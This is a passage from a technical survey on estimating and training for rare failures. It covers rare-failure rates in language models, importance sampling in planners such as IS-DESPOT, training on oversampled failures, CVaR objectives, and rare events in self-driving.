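The overall risk of failure can be high even if no single prompt is especially risky. Forecasts of this risk assume that future prompts resemble those in the test. New kinds of users, or people who adapt their prompts to get around the model's safeguards, would break this assumption.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need and in how rare an event anyone has checked them on.

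| Method | What varies | What the tester needs | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts | Prompt | Model weights and a formula for the prompt distribution | 1 in a billion |
| Extrapolation or splitting in activation space | Prompt | Model weights and realistic assumptions about activations | 1 in a billion |
| Proposal with adjusted activations | Answer | Model weights and examples of the failure | about 1 in 10,000 |
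| Trained proposal | Answer | Model weights and a training signal | 1 in a billion |
| Weighted ensemble | Answer | Activations, or a score for partial answers | about 1 in 80,000 |
| Forecast from the riskiest prompts | Both | Typical prompts and an elicitation probability for each | worst of 90,000 prompts |

For failures that occur more than about once in 10,000 answers, plain sampling is usually practical and has the fewest ways to go wrong. For much rarer failures on a known prompt, a trained proposal is the best-supported method, if the tester can find a suitable training signal. A weighted ensemble is better if the definition of failure may change, but its efficiency gains have been modest. Testers who can use a model only through its public interface are limited to repeated sampling, perhaps combined with a forecast.

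A tester can estimate the risk of a whole service by estimating the elicitation probability of each prompt in a representative sample, then forecasting from the largest values. Angell and colleagues tried a similar approach on 7,725 reworded requests. Using their estimates for 30% of the requests, they accurately predicted how risky the worst of the others would be.

None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools over many steps, where the importance weights could be far more uneven than in a 50-token answer.

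Grading errors also limit every method. In a check of *Humanity's First Exam*, a second model flagged the grading of about 0.3% of all answers as questionable. That share hardly affects a comparison between 97.8% and 91.2%, but it is 3,000 times a failure rate of one in a million. A person should therefore read the answers that contribute most to an estimate.

### Reporting a test that found no failure

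If a plain test finds no failures, the report should give the rule-of-three upper bound instead of a rate of zero. It should also state the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt separately. Suppose a tester samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If one prompt in 5,000 always causes a failure, the test has an 82% chance of missing all such prompts, however many answers the tester samples per prompt. The 100,000 clean answers would only show that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 prompts always cause a failure.

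An estimate of zero from importance sampling, splitting or a weighted ensemble does not provide such a bound, because the method may have missed the failure. The tester should report it as a search that found nothing, along with the method's results on a similar event of known probability.

The report should also give the sampling settings, which should match those used after release, and how many failures a day the bound would still allow.

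## Planning with deliberately sampled rare events

An agent can use importance sampling inside its planner so that dangerous events appear even in a small sample. This helps when the agent has to act within a second and has no time to run thousands of simulations to estimate the probability of every possible accident. *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2016) introduced IS-DESPOT, which adds importance sampling to DESPOT, a planner that searches for the best policy across a fixed set of random scenarios.

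### The asymmetric tiger problem

Luo and colleagues use a variant of the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning research, to illustrate the need for deliberately sampling rare events. A tiger is behind the left-hand door with 99% probability and behind the right-hand door with 1% probability. Opening the right-hand door earns 10 if the tiger is on the left and loses 10,000 if it is not. The agent can also listen, which reduces its reward by 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

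Suppose the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is behind the right door falls to

0.01 × 0.15 / (0.01 × 0.15 + 0.99 × 0.85) ≈ 0.18%

and opening that door is worth

0.99822 × 10 − 0.00178 × 10,000 ≈ −7.8

The agent should therefore listen again. A second reassuring sound would reduce the probability to about 0.03% and make opening the door worth about +6.9.

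After the first sound, however, there is a 41% chance that none of 500 ordinary samples has the tiger behind the right door. The planner then values opening that door at +10 and opens it one sound too early.

### Drawing and weighting the scenarios

IS-DESPOT makes each decision as follows:

1. It draws K scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which can change both the starting state and what happens at each later step.
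2. It gives each scenario a weight at every step. The weight is the product of the ratios p/q for the starting state and all the steps so far.
3. It multiplies each reward by the weight at that step and by the usual discount for time.
4. It works back from the end of the search tree. At each node it keeps the action with the highest weighted value, or the default policy if that does better.
5. It takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens and plans again.

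The estimated value of a policy is

V̂ = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ wₖ,ₜ γᵗ rₖ,ₜ

where rₖ,ₜ is the reward at step t of scenario k and wₖ,ₜ is the weight up to that step. Like DESPOT, the planner also subtracts a penalty for each node in the plan.

Suppose that after one reassuring sound, 21 of 100 scenarios have the tiger behind the right door. Each of these has a weight of 0.0085, and each of the others has a weight of 1.26. The planner values opening the door at

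(21 × 0.0085 × −10,000 + 79 × 1.26 × 10) / 100 ≈ −7.9

which is close to the true value. A planner that drew the same scenarios but left out the weights would put it at about −2,100. It would need five reassuring sounds in a row, instead of two, before opening the door looked worthwhile.

Luo and colleagues prove that IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's guarantee of a near-optimal plan, but the bound on the plan's shortfall is now also proportional to the largest possible weight. That weight is at least 1, so the bound is never tighter than DESPOT's, which was already too loose to rule out taking the shortcut. If the weight can reach 2 at each step and the planner looks 20 steps ahead, the bound is about a million times looser. The argument for using IS-DESPOT therefore depends on its experimental results.

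### Learning where to sample

To estimate the value of one policy, the best proposal draws each starting state s in proportion to

b(s) · √(mean² + variance)

where b(s) is the state's current probability, and the mean and variance are those of the return that follows from it. The variance matters because the planner estimates each state's value from random runs. A state with an average return of zero still needs many samples if some runs from it end in disaster.

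In the tiger problem, Luo and colleagues measured these quantities by running ordinary DESPOT in simulation. The return had a mean of 4.4 and a variance of 7.3 with the tiger on the left, and a mean of −66 and a variance of about 567,000 with the tiger on the right. The square root of the squared mean plus the variance is therefore about 5.1 for the left and 756 for the right. Multiplying these by the probabilities of each side, 99% for the left and 1% for the right, gives 5.1 and 7.6, so the proposal puts the tiger on the right in 60% of scenarios.

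Applying the same factors after one reassuring sound gives the 21% used above. The chance that 32 scenarios sampled this way all miss the tiger on the right is then about one in 1,800, compared with 94% for 32 ordinary samples.

Larger problems have too many states to measure individually. Luo and colleagues therefore ran DESPOT 50,000 times on each task and recorded the return that followed each state. They sorted the states into bins using a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and calculated the mean and variance of the returns in each bin. They report that two to five features are usually enough.

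### Results on five tasks

The table shows the average return on each task, with one second of planning per decision. POMCP is a version of UCT for problems where the agent cannot observe the state directly. Normalized weights are weights divided by their sum.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, plain weights | IS-DESPOT, normalized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric tiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
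| Collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294 | 318 | 315 | 327 |

On the tiger problem, both versions of IS-DESPOT were near-optimal with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach a comparable level with 500.

In the collision task, an aircraft crosses a grid toward a moving obstacle that it can locate only roughly, and the penalty for a collision is 1,000. The improvement exceeds the margin of error only with normalized weights. In the demining task, a robot searches a 10-by-10 field in which each cell has a 5% chance of containing a mine. It earns 10 for each mine it reports correctly and loses 1,000 if it steps on one. IS-DESPOT did better because it set off fewer mines.

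RockSample, in which a robot collects valuable rocks, has no rare and critical states, and IS-DESPOT performed about as well as DESPOT there. In Pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the player cannot always see the ghosts, only normalized weights improved the score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the high variance of unnormalized weights in such a complex task.

They also tested the planner on a single-seater vehicle driving among pedestrians. Near misses with DESPOT had three main causes: pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, repeated failures to slow down, and distracted pedestrians who walked into the vehicle. They hand-built a proposal that made all three more common. In a staged test, a pedestrian abruptly turned toward the vehicle's path. DESPOT had sampled almost no such turns and had already accelerated, so the vehicle needed an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle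 had kept a steady speed and slowed down in time.

In a simulation of similar conditions, with 15,000 runs for each planner, IS-DESPOT's collision rate was just over a quarter of DESPOT's, and its travel time was similar. Both rates were below one in 1,000, so each planner had at most about 15 collisions and the ratio is approximate. Raising the collision penalty did little to reduce DESPOT's rate. This would be expected if DESPOT was failing to sample collisions, because a penalty has no effect on a plan when none of the sampled scenarios includes a collision.

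### Why a small sample should favour extreme outcomes

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu make a more general argument for the same strategy in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They consider a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a billion, which is an expected loss of 1,000. An agent that samples outcomes at their natural rates needs almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of sampling the disaster at least once.

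They propose utility-weighted sampling, which draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times the distance of its utility from the average. When the average is unknown, the agent can use zero instead, so that

q(x) ∝ p(x) · |u(x)|

A single sample then includes the disaster about 99.9% of the time. In Russian roulette, with a loss of a billion for dying and a gain of 1 for surviving, an agent needs only one such sample to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time, compared with 51 ordinary samples.

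The agent normalizes the weights, which makes the estimate biased when there are few samples. With one sample the weight cancels out, so an agent that samples the bullet values the game at minus a billion, about six times worse than its true value. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it comes with a much lower variance. As the number of samples s grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/s² and the variance only in proportion to 1/s, so the variance soon matters more. This argument is weakest for samples of one or two, where the bias is largest.

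With this proposal and normalized weights, the estimate is positive if most samples are gains and negative if most are losses, so an agent can decide by counting them. For the delivery robot's shortcut, the proposal draws an accident 83% of the time. A robot that counts 11 of these samples refuses the shortcut on 99.5% of trips, while with 11 ordinary samples it would refuse on about 0.1%.

This caution is a drawback when the risk is worth taking. If the penalty for an accident is 5,000 instead of 50,000, the shortcut is worth about +0.5 per trip, and the proposal draws an accident a third of the time. With 11 samples from this proposal, the robot wrongly refuses the shortcut on 12% of trips. With 11 ordinary samples, it would almost always make the correct choice and take the shortcut.

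Lieder and colleagues argue that people sample in this way too. They asked participants to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in a year and to rate how extreme each event was. Participants overestimated extreme events more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between extremity and overestimation, and overestimated murder by a factor of 159. But the extreme events were mostly the rarer ones, so either extremity or rarity could have caused the overestimation. Better support comes from earlier experiments by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, in which people overestimated the frequency of extreme payoffs that were no rarer than moderate ones.

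More direct tests count against the theory. Li, Falbén and colleagues (2024), in *Probability, but not utility, influences repeated mental simulations of risky events*, asked 28 people to imagine drawing numbered slips from a bag and to say each result aloud for four minutes. The numbers stood for points won, points lost or nothing. For 27 of them, a model in which the stakes had no effect fitted better than utility-weighted sampling. The stakes were at most ten points, worth a penny each, so the result is weak evidence of how people imagine disasters. *Does Outcome Utility Bias the Mental Simulations of Risky Events?* reports four such experiments with 206 participants in total. Most participants showed no effect of the stakes, though a minority were consistently optimistic.

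*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2024) finds that people overweight extreme outcomes, separately from their tendency to underweight rare ones. The statistical case for having a machine oversample extreme outcomes does not depend on which account of human choice is right.

### Choosing the proposal

The proposal can come from an engineer, from offline simulation or from a neural network. In *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022), a network learns the proposal in a game against the planner. A proposal that seems intuitive may not improve planning. Luo and colleagues hand-built a proposal for Pocman that made the ghosts chase the player more often at every distance, and it scored 317, no better than DESPOT. The learned proposal, which scored 327, also made chases more common, but by an amount that depended on the ghost's distance. On the real vehicle,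 the researchers had too little driving data to learn a proposal, so they built one from the near misses.

A serious weakness of a learned proposal is that its training data come from ordinary sampling. A hazard that occurs in one run in a million has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50,000 runs. If it doesn't appear, the estimated mean and variance will not reflect it, and nothing will lead the planner to sample it more often. Luo and colleagues suggest using each proposal to collect the training data for the next. This should improve the estimates for hazards that the first proposal already samples more often, but it may never reveal a hazard that the first round missed.

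The proposal might even exclude a hazard. In the collision task, the learned factor was exactly zero when the obstacle was at least ten rows away with five steps left, which was correct because the aircraft and the obstacle could not meet in that time. But the factor would also be zero for a bin in which every recorded run had zero reward, even if a disaster was possible there. A defensive mixture prevents this by drawing some scenarios from the natural distribution.

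An engineer also has to choose between plain and normalized weights. Normalized weights often have lower variance, and they did better in the collision task and in Pocman, but they can be badly wrong with very few samples. For example, the shortcut's true value is −4. If the robot draws one sample of it from the utility-weighted proposal, the estimate is either −50,000 or +1 with normalized weights, and either −6 or +6 with plain weights. Both methods usually get the sign right, but anyone deciding how much to pay for insurance or better brakes also needs the size.

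Finally, a proposal that favours large losses and gains can waste computation on remote possibilities. If the robot's model included the stranger from Pascal's mugging, probability times size would be 10,000 for the stranger's offer, compared with 5 for the accident and 1 for an uneventful trip. Utility-weighted sampling would spend more than 99.9% of its samples on the stranger, leaving on average less than one sample in a set of 500 for everything else. Engineers can limit the share of samples that any one event receives. Unlike setting the event's probability to zero, a limit affects only the precision of the estimate, because the weights still correct for how often the planner draws the event.

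Planting a hazard is a useful test here too. If the planner misses the hazard more often with importance sampling than without it, the proposal distribution is shifting samples away from dangers it does not cover.

### Other recent work on sampling in planners

Several planners published in 2025 and 2026 also change how the agent samples, but for other purposes. In *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) use importance weights to keep the planner's sampled states consistent with its latest observation. Without such a correction, they explain, the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with search depth. Their method moves the samples in small steps toward the states that best fit the observation. This gives a more accurate estimate of the current state, but it does not make the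 planner sample improbable dangers more often.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) addresses another source of wasted simulations, samples that are impossible given what the agent knows. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two cells contains an obstacle. A learned generator that receives only each cell's probability, 50%, would get the same input if the agent knew instead that either both cells or neither contained one. It must therefore sample the same way in both situations, and in at least one of them, at least half of its samples are impossible. The paper's planner gives the generator a summary that includes how the cells depend on each other. A proposal for rare events could have the same fault if it made each cause of an accident more common without accounting for which causes can occur together.

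*BC-MPPI* (2025) samples low-risk sequences of the agent's own actions more often. This can help the planner find a safe plan, but not discover that a plan is dangerous. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) changes the objective instead. It adapts three existing planners to give more weight to the worst outcomes and reports lower tail risk on standard test problems. Like the planners of Trinh and colleagues, these planners can only give weight to bad outcomes that have been sampled. An engineer could sample more of them by combining such an objective with importance sampling, or with the splitting that Kim and colleagues added to tree search.

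Sometimes the planner can avoid sampling the hazard. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) samples some of the unknown quantities and calculates the expectation over the others exactly. In a search for victims in several rooms, the robot still made unnecessary detours when it used this method only to track where the victims might be. It took more direct routes when it also used the method to predict outcomes inside the search tree. Subtracting a known hazard's expected penalty from each plan's score is a simple case of the same idea.

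## Training on failures more often than they occur

A planner can deliberately sample dangers each time it makes a decision, but a trained policy acts without simulating anything, so it allows for a rare failure only if training covered that failure often enough. Engineers who know a hazard's probability and severity can subtract the expected penalty from the reward, but this doesn't teach a robot what to do when a wheel starts to slip. The robot has to practise that, and if slips occur on one trip in 10,000, ordinary training will include very few of them.

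Engineers can make the simulator produce failures more often, but they then have to decide whether to correct for the change with importance weights. If they do, the agent still learns to maximize its expected return in the real world. Otherwise, it learns to maximize its expected return in a more dangerous world and becomes more cautious.

### What the correction changes

The table shows the value the delivery robot would learn for the shortcut. The last column covers the variant in which the penalty for an accident is 5,000 and the shortcut is worth taking.

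| Accidents in training | Loss of 50,000 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 trips, the natural rate | −4 | +0.5 |
| Half of trips, with weights | −4 | +0.5 |
| 1 in 100 trips, without weights | −499 | −49 |
| Half of trips, without weights | −25,000 | −2,500 |

Making accidents k times as common in training without weights has almost the same effect as multiplying the penalty by k. If an accident has a penalty of 50,000, the robot should refuse the shortcut anyway, so leaving out the weights does no harm. If the penalty is 5,000, the shortcut is a good route, but leaving out the weights makes the robot refuse it. Even doubling the accident rate reduces that shortcut's estimated value to about zero.

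The first two rows give the same average, but the weighted version needs far fewer trips to reach it. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) considers a gradient that is zero unless an event with probability p occurs. If the gradient's mean is G, its variance is

G² (1/p − 1)

If engineers raise the event's probability from 1 in 10,000 to one half and weight the samples to correct for the change, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of about 10,000. This assumes that the training update preserves the size of the penalty, but normalization can cancel it.

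### Changing the probability of a known event

Frank, Mannor and Precup's 2008 paper gave an early algorithm for weighted training. It applies to events that the agent's current action does not cause, such as a gust of wind, though their probability can differ between states. The engineers need to know the event's true probability ε and be able to change it in the simulator. The algorithm then estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy:

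1. Begin with an altered probability ε̂ of one half in every state.
2. At each step, use ε̂ to decide whether the event happens, and simulate the result.
3. Calculate the weight w, which is ε/ε̂ if the event happened and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it did not.
4. Move the value estimate V(s) toward w(r + γV(s′)), where r is the reward and s′ the next state.
5. Keep running estimates of how much the event (T) and ordinary outcomes (U) contribute to the state's value, and set ε̂ to |T| / (|T| + |U|), within fixed limits above 0 and below 1.

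For a robot already on the shortcut, T is −5 and U is about 1, so the algorithm would settle on sampling an accident in 83% of trips. This rate is also the best proposal for estimating the shortcut's return.

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on small random problems in which the event had a probability of 1 in 1,000. Ordinary learning did worse even when it was given 2,300 steps for each step of their method. They then evaluated a policy for running a ten-city telecommunications network in which each link failed about once in four years. The algorithm made each link fail about every 54 days. Its value estimate settled quickly, while the ordinary estimate remained noisy and took much longer to reach the same value.

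This algorithm evaluates a policy but does not improve it. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state to learn which is best. They proved that their version converges to the best policy under standard conditions. Their agent decides which of several small local servers should handle a mobile user's computing, and whether to pay for a backup on another server. In the simplest test, a failure without a backup cost 4,000 and had a 1% chance at each step, so the expected cost was 40 per step.

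The weighted method learned to keep a backup on a different server from the main service. In a larger test with nine locations, its policy cost more than the alternatives while the servers were working, but less on average. Plain Q-learning did worse even though it could also place backups. Failures at a 1% rate would occur many times in a long training run, so the problem was probably noisy estimates rather than a lack of examples.

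### Choosing the simulator's conditions along with the policy

Engineers often do not know which conditions cause failures. They can control the wind, friction and sensor errors in the simulator, but not the probability of a crash. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy with a weighted gradient, and the second changes the distribution of conditions to reduce that gradient's variance. The second update should find important rare conditions without anyone specifying them. In a workshop version, *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, the method clearly beat an ordinary policy gradient on a simulated robot arm and on three versions of a task where a car must climb out of a valley.

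Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that calculating OFFER's weights requires a full model of how the environment changes from step to step, and that the weights can become unstable. Their own method trains without weights but judges the result by the true probabilities. In each round, it does the following:

1. Choose a distribution of conditions, run the current policy under it and update the policy without correction.
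2. Run the new policy across the whole range of conditions and average the returns using their true probabilities.
3. Record the distribution, the result and a "fingerprint" of the policy, which is a short summary of the states it visits or the actions it takes.
4. Use these records to predict which distribution will improve the next policy most.

With the shortcut, the robot would learn to refuse after a round with too many accidents. Its average return, measured in step 2, would then have fallen from +0.5 to zero, and the method would learn to choose fewer accidents. Step 2 is practical only when a few variables describe the conditions.

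In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had a 2% chance of being offered a large bonus for running at twice the usual speed. Under both an ordinary policy gradient and OFFER, the runner learned to ignore the bonus. Fingerprint policy optimization raised the bonus's frequency in training to between 50% and 60%, and the runner learned to pursue it. In another test, a four-legged robot had a 5% chance of damage if it ran too fast. With ordinary training, the robot learned to run faster and then lost reward because of the damage. Fingerprint policy optimization made damage about ten times as likely in training, and the robot learned to stay below the dangerous speed. Training with a fixed damage rate of between 30% and 70% eventually worked equally well, but the robot learned more slowly at first.

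Each of these events had a probability of at least 2%, so the tests show more about how to learn from infrequent events than about how to find extremely rare ones.

### Practising from just before a failure

Another approach is to start some training runs in a dangerous situation, without changing the simulator's probabilities. Suppose a robot's wheel slips off a kerb once in 10,000 trips, and the robot can recover with the right manoeuvre. If a tenth of its training runs start at the slip, it gets about 1,000 attempts at recovering in 10,000 runs, instead of about one.

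The runs that teach the robot to recover need no weights, because the expected return after a slip does not depend on how often training starts there. But the robot must decide to approach the kerb slowly before it slips, so it still has to learn that decision from ordinary starts. The argument also fails if the robot cannot observe what made the situation dangerous. If half of its runs start on ice that its sensors cannot detect, it will learn to drive as if half of all roads were icy.

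Something similar may have happened in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018). Its agent still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the researchers began some runs from the same states as earlier runs that had gone badly. The agent then navigated more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve.

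Recent work has focused on which situations to practise and how much. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) found that a simulated robot learned well when 30% of sampled starts came from difficult points in its task, but much worse when 50% did. In the runs that failed, the robot succeeded from the difficult points but not from the normal starting position. *Where It Breaks* (2026) trained a vision-language model to play Pac-Man and used restarts only in the last stage of training. During development, small changes in the restart position had sometimes made the rest of the game much easier.

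Practising wherever the agent fails most often can be a mistake. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) restarts about half of its games from stored situations and favours those that account for the most losses, but it also gives an example in which this rule picks the wrong stage to practise. An agent has a 60% chance of passing the first of two stages and a 50% chance of then passing the second, so it loses 40% of games at the first stage and 30% at the second. Raising the first chance by 10 percentage points increases overall success by 5 points, while raising the second by the same amount increases it by 6.

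*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the spread of outcomes instead, in training language models. It restarts from a partial answer s with a probability proportional to

d(s) · σ(s)

where d(s) is how often the model reaches s and σ(s) is the standard deviation of the reward from there. Weights then correct for the change. With rewards of 0 and 1, a partial answer that fails half the time has a σ of 0.5, while one that fails once in 10,000 times has a σ of 0.01. The method therefore concentrates on points where the outcome is still open. Since the rewards do not record how bad a failure is, it would give a disastrous failure no extra practice.

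### Replaying recorded failures and collecting new ones

Many agents store their past experience and train on random samples from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) showed that, in an artificial task where success was rare, an agent that always replayed the most useful step learned exponentially faster than one that replayed steps at random. Real agents don't know which step is most useful, so the paper's method approximates this choice. An agent that replays failures more often than they occurred must weight its samples for the same reason as a simulator that produces failures more often.

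Replay also helps prevent forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid a danger, the recorded accidents eventually drop out of its store. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports that agents then return to the dangerous states, however large the penalty was. The paper proposes keeping a separate store of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and using them to train a network to recognize danger. *Trial without Error* (2017) measured the problem in an agent that had already mastered Pong. As training continued, the probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

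Replaying one accident 1,000 times does not teach the robot about other kinds of accident. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, compare N copies of one example with N different examples whose gradients have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the average gradient from the different examples is smaller by a factor of

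(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

so ten unrelated failures give a tenth of the variance of one failure repeated ten times.

Engineers can use an optimizer to look for new failures, but they have to track how likely each one is. Suppose a search finds 100 ways for a different shortcut to end in a loss of 50,000, each with a probability of one in 100 million. Together they reduce the shortcut's value by only 0.05. If the engineers put them into 1% of training trips without weights, the robot will treat the shortcut as a loss of about 499 per trip.

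Building on earlier work with self-driving cars, He and colleagues run the current policy, train a small network to predict which scenarios will end in failure, and collect more training data from the risky ones, while leaving every scenario some chance of being selected. To correct for this oversampling, they resample the data so that scenarios appear at approximately their true frequencies, then use it to train a specialist copy of the policy. When the robot runs, a risk score determines whether the specialist or the original policy takes control.

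The table shows the failure rates in the three tests that used expert demonstrations for training. LIBERO and RoboTwin are sets of simulated manipulation tasks, and the physical robot had to pick up a banana and put it in the right place. The fourth column gives the failure rates for the same switching method with a policy trained on randomly chosen data.

| Test | Original policy | Specialist alone | Random data, with switching | Specialist, with switching |
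|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.87% | 2.13% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin | 14.4% | 16.3% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Physical robot | 11.2% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 3.7% |

On both simulated sets, the specialist alone failed more often than the original policy, and the improvement appeared only with switching. The advantage over random data is uncertain. On LIBERO, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, and the 50 physical trials had an effective sample size of only about 12. In a fourth test, a simulated four-legged robot's failure rate fell from 3.6 to 1.5 in 10,000, though much of the drop came from adjusting the switching threshold after training.

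### Training on the worst returns

Engineers who want a cautious agent can change its objective to maximizing conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the shortcut with a loss of 5,000, the CVaR at 1% is −49. Training with accidents on 1% of trips and no weights gave the same value, because CVaR at 1% in effect makes the worst outcomes up to 100 times as likely. The advantage of CVaR is that designers explicitly state how much caution they want by choosing α.

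The standard method runs a batch of episodes, keeps the worst share α and computes the gradient from those. With 400 episodes and an α of 1%, it uses four and discards the other 396. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the method can also miss the strategy it is meant to find, a problem they call "blindness to success".

Their example is a maze with a short path and a long one. A guard watches the short path in 20% of episodes and deducts an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The long path is better for an agent that cares about the worst 5% of episodes. In training, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%, so it never learned from them. Usually, the agent had wandered until time ran out in all of the worst episodes. These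 episodes had identical returns, so the gradient was zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a quarter of episodes tie for the worst return, a method that trains on the worst 5% of 400 episodes has less than a one-in-10-million chance of escaping the zero gradient within a million updates.

The CeSoR algorithm makes two changes. It first trains on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α of them, so the agent can discover good strategies early on. It also uses the cross-entropy method to choose more dangerous conditions, such as a guard who is present more often, and weights the results to account for this. A fifth of the episodes keep the original conditions, in case different conditions become dangerous as the agent improves.

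CeSoR learned the long path, while versions with only one of the two changes did not. In a driving game, the agent had to follow an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes, so this event was not very rare either. CeSoR kept a safer distance than a risk-neutral agent and reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28%. In a third test, CeSoR ran five servers and added more at busy times, whereas the standard CVaR method always ran eight.

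*A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) objects that engineers often cannot control the environment in this way. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) does not require such control. It keeps every episode and reduces any return above a cap C to C. The paper proves that maximizing the average capped return also maximizes CVaR if C equals the return that the best policy falls below with probability α. Engineers do not know this value in advance, so the program estimates it during training. For the shortcut, the cap would be zero, so an uneventful trip would count for no more than the usual route, while an accident would still count in full. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second objective so that the program can also learn from every episode, but neither method helps if no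 episode contains an accident.

### Signs that oversampling has gone wrong

A few samples with very large weights can dominate a training update, as they can dominate an estimate, and the policy then changes erratically. Engineers should log the largest share of each update contributed by a single run.

A common response is to clip the weights, but this can remove most of the correction. Greenberg and colleagues clip theirs to between 1/5 and 5, which leaves the correction intact only if the event is at most five times as common in training as in reality. If half of the robot's training trips end in an accident, the correct weight for an accident is 0.0002, and clipping raises it to 0.2. The shortcut with a loss of 5,000 then appears to be worth −499 instead of +0.5.

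Average reward in a simulator full of failures will not show whether the agent is too cautious. The engineers should test it at natural frequencies on a hazard worth accepting, such as the shortcut. They should also test ordinary tasks from ordinary starting points throughout training, to check that the agent has not lost normal skill. He et al. demonstrated the trade-off in a simple classification task. Training on ten kinds of exception instead of one raised accuracy on the nine added kinds from 45% to 77%. But the batch size was fixed, so training included fewer ordinary cases, and accuracy on those fell from 92% to 71%.

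The agent may also learn a response that works only in the simulator. If every simulated gust comes from the left, the robot may learn to lean left whenever the wind rises. Testing the agent on variations of the failure that it has not practised will reveal this. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) offers a partial remedy when some real data exist. It starts from the gradient on real data, subtracts the simulator's version of that gradient on the same data, and adds back a weighted version from many simulated runs. The two simulator terms cancel on average, so the simulator's errors do not bias the update. The method gives little protection if the simulator misrepresents a failure that is missing from the real data.

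### When nobody has observed the failure

Calculating a weight requires the failure's true probability. Frank and colleagues assumed that engineers knew this probability and expected it to be difficult to learn from data. If a failure has never occurred, engineers can add it to the simulator and choose a plausible range of probabilities based on outside evidence, such as accidents with similar robots.

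If the whole range lies on one side of the shortcut's break-even risk, the robot's decision is clear, and the engineers can base the training weights on any value in the range. If the range includes the break-even risk, they should look for better evidence or decide openly to be cautious. One cautious option is to train with the upper end of the range, which makes the assumed risk explicit.

Extreme-value theory can sometimes estimate losses larger than any on record. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) used it to train policies that protect against financial losses, focusing on the worst 0.1% of outcomes. In tests, these policies behaved much like ones trained only on the recorded losses, except in extreme scenarios. More training data did not consistently improve either kind of policy. Extrapolation makes sense for a market crash because a crash is a larger version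 of an ordinary fall in prices. It would not help the robot anticipate a wheel coming off, because smaller losses from other causes contain no information about that.

If a failure is too harmful to risk even once, engineers need a safeguard that does not depend on what the agent has learned. *Trial without Error* notes that ordinary reinforcement learners avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it. In its experiments, a person blocked such actions during training. When the researchers removed the block and relied on penalties instead, the agent kept taking catastrophic actions, so this kind of block has to stay in place after training.

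## Driving policies and rare road events

Self-driving cars face most of the problems described so far. A car may learn from recorded driving, plan with a few hundred sampled futures, and go into service after tests that included few or no serious crashes. But these cars also have a public record of hundreds of millions of miles, which engineers can compare with human drivers' crash rates.

### Why recorded driving teaches rare events badly

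A common way to train a driving policy is imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to predict what a human driver did at each recorded moment. Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that such methods perform well in common scenes but may fail in safety-critical ones.

One reason is a lack of examples. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024), a shorter version of the same paper, reports that the data imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds a million to one. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

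Rare moments also have little weight in the average error that training minimizes. Suppose one recorded moment in a million is critical, and the network's error is 10 there and 0.01 everywhere else. Eliminating the critical error would lower the average by only 0.1%, about as much as reducing the error in ordinary driving by 0.1%.

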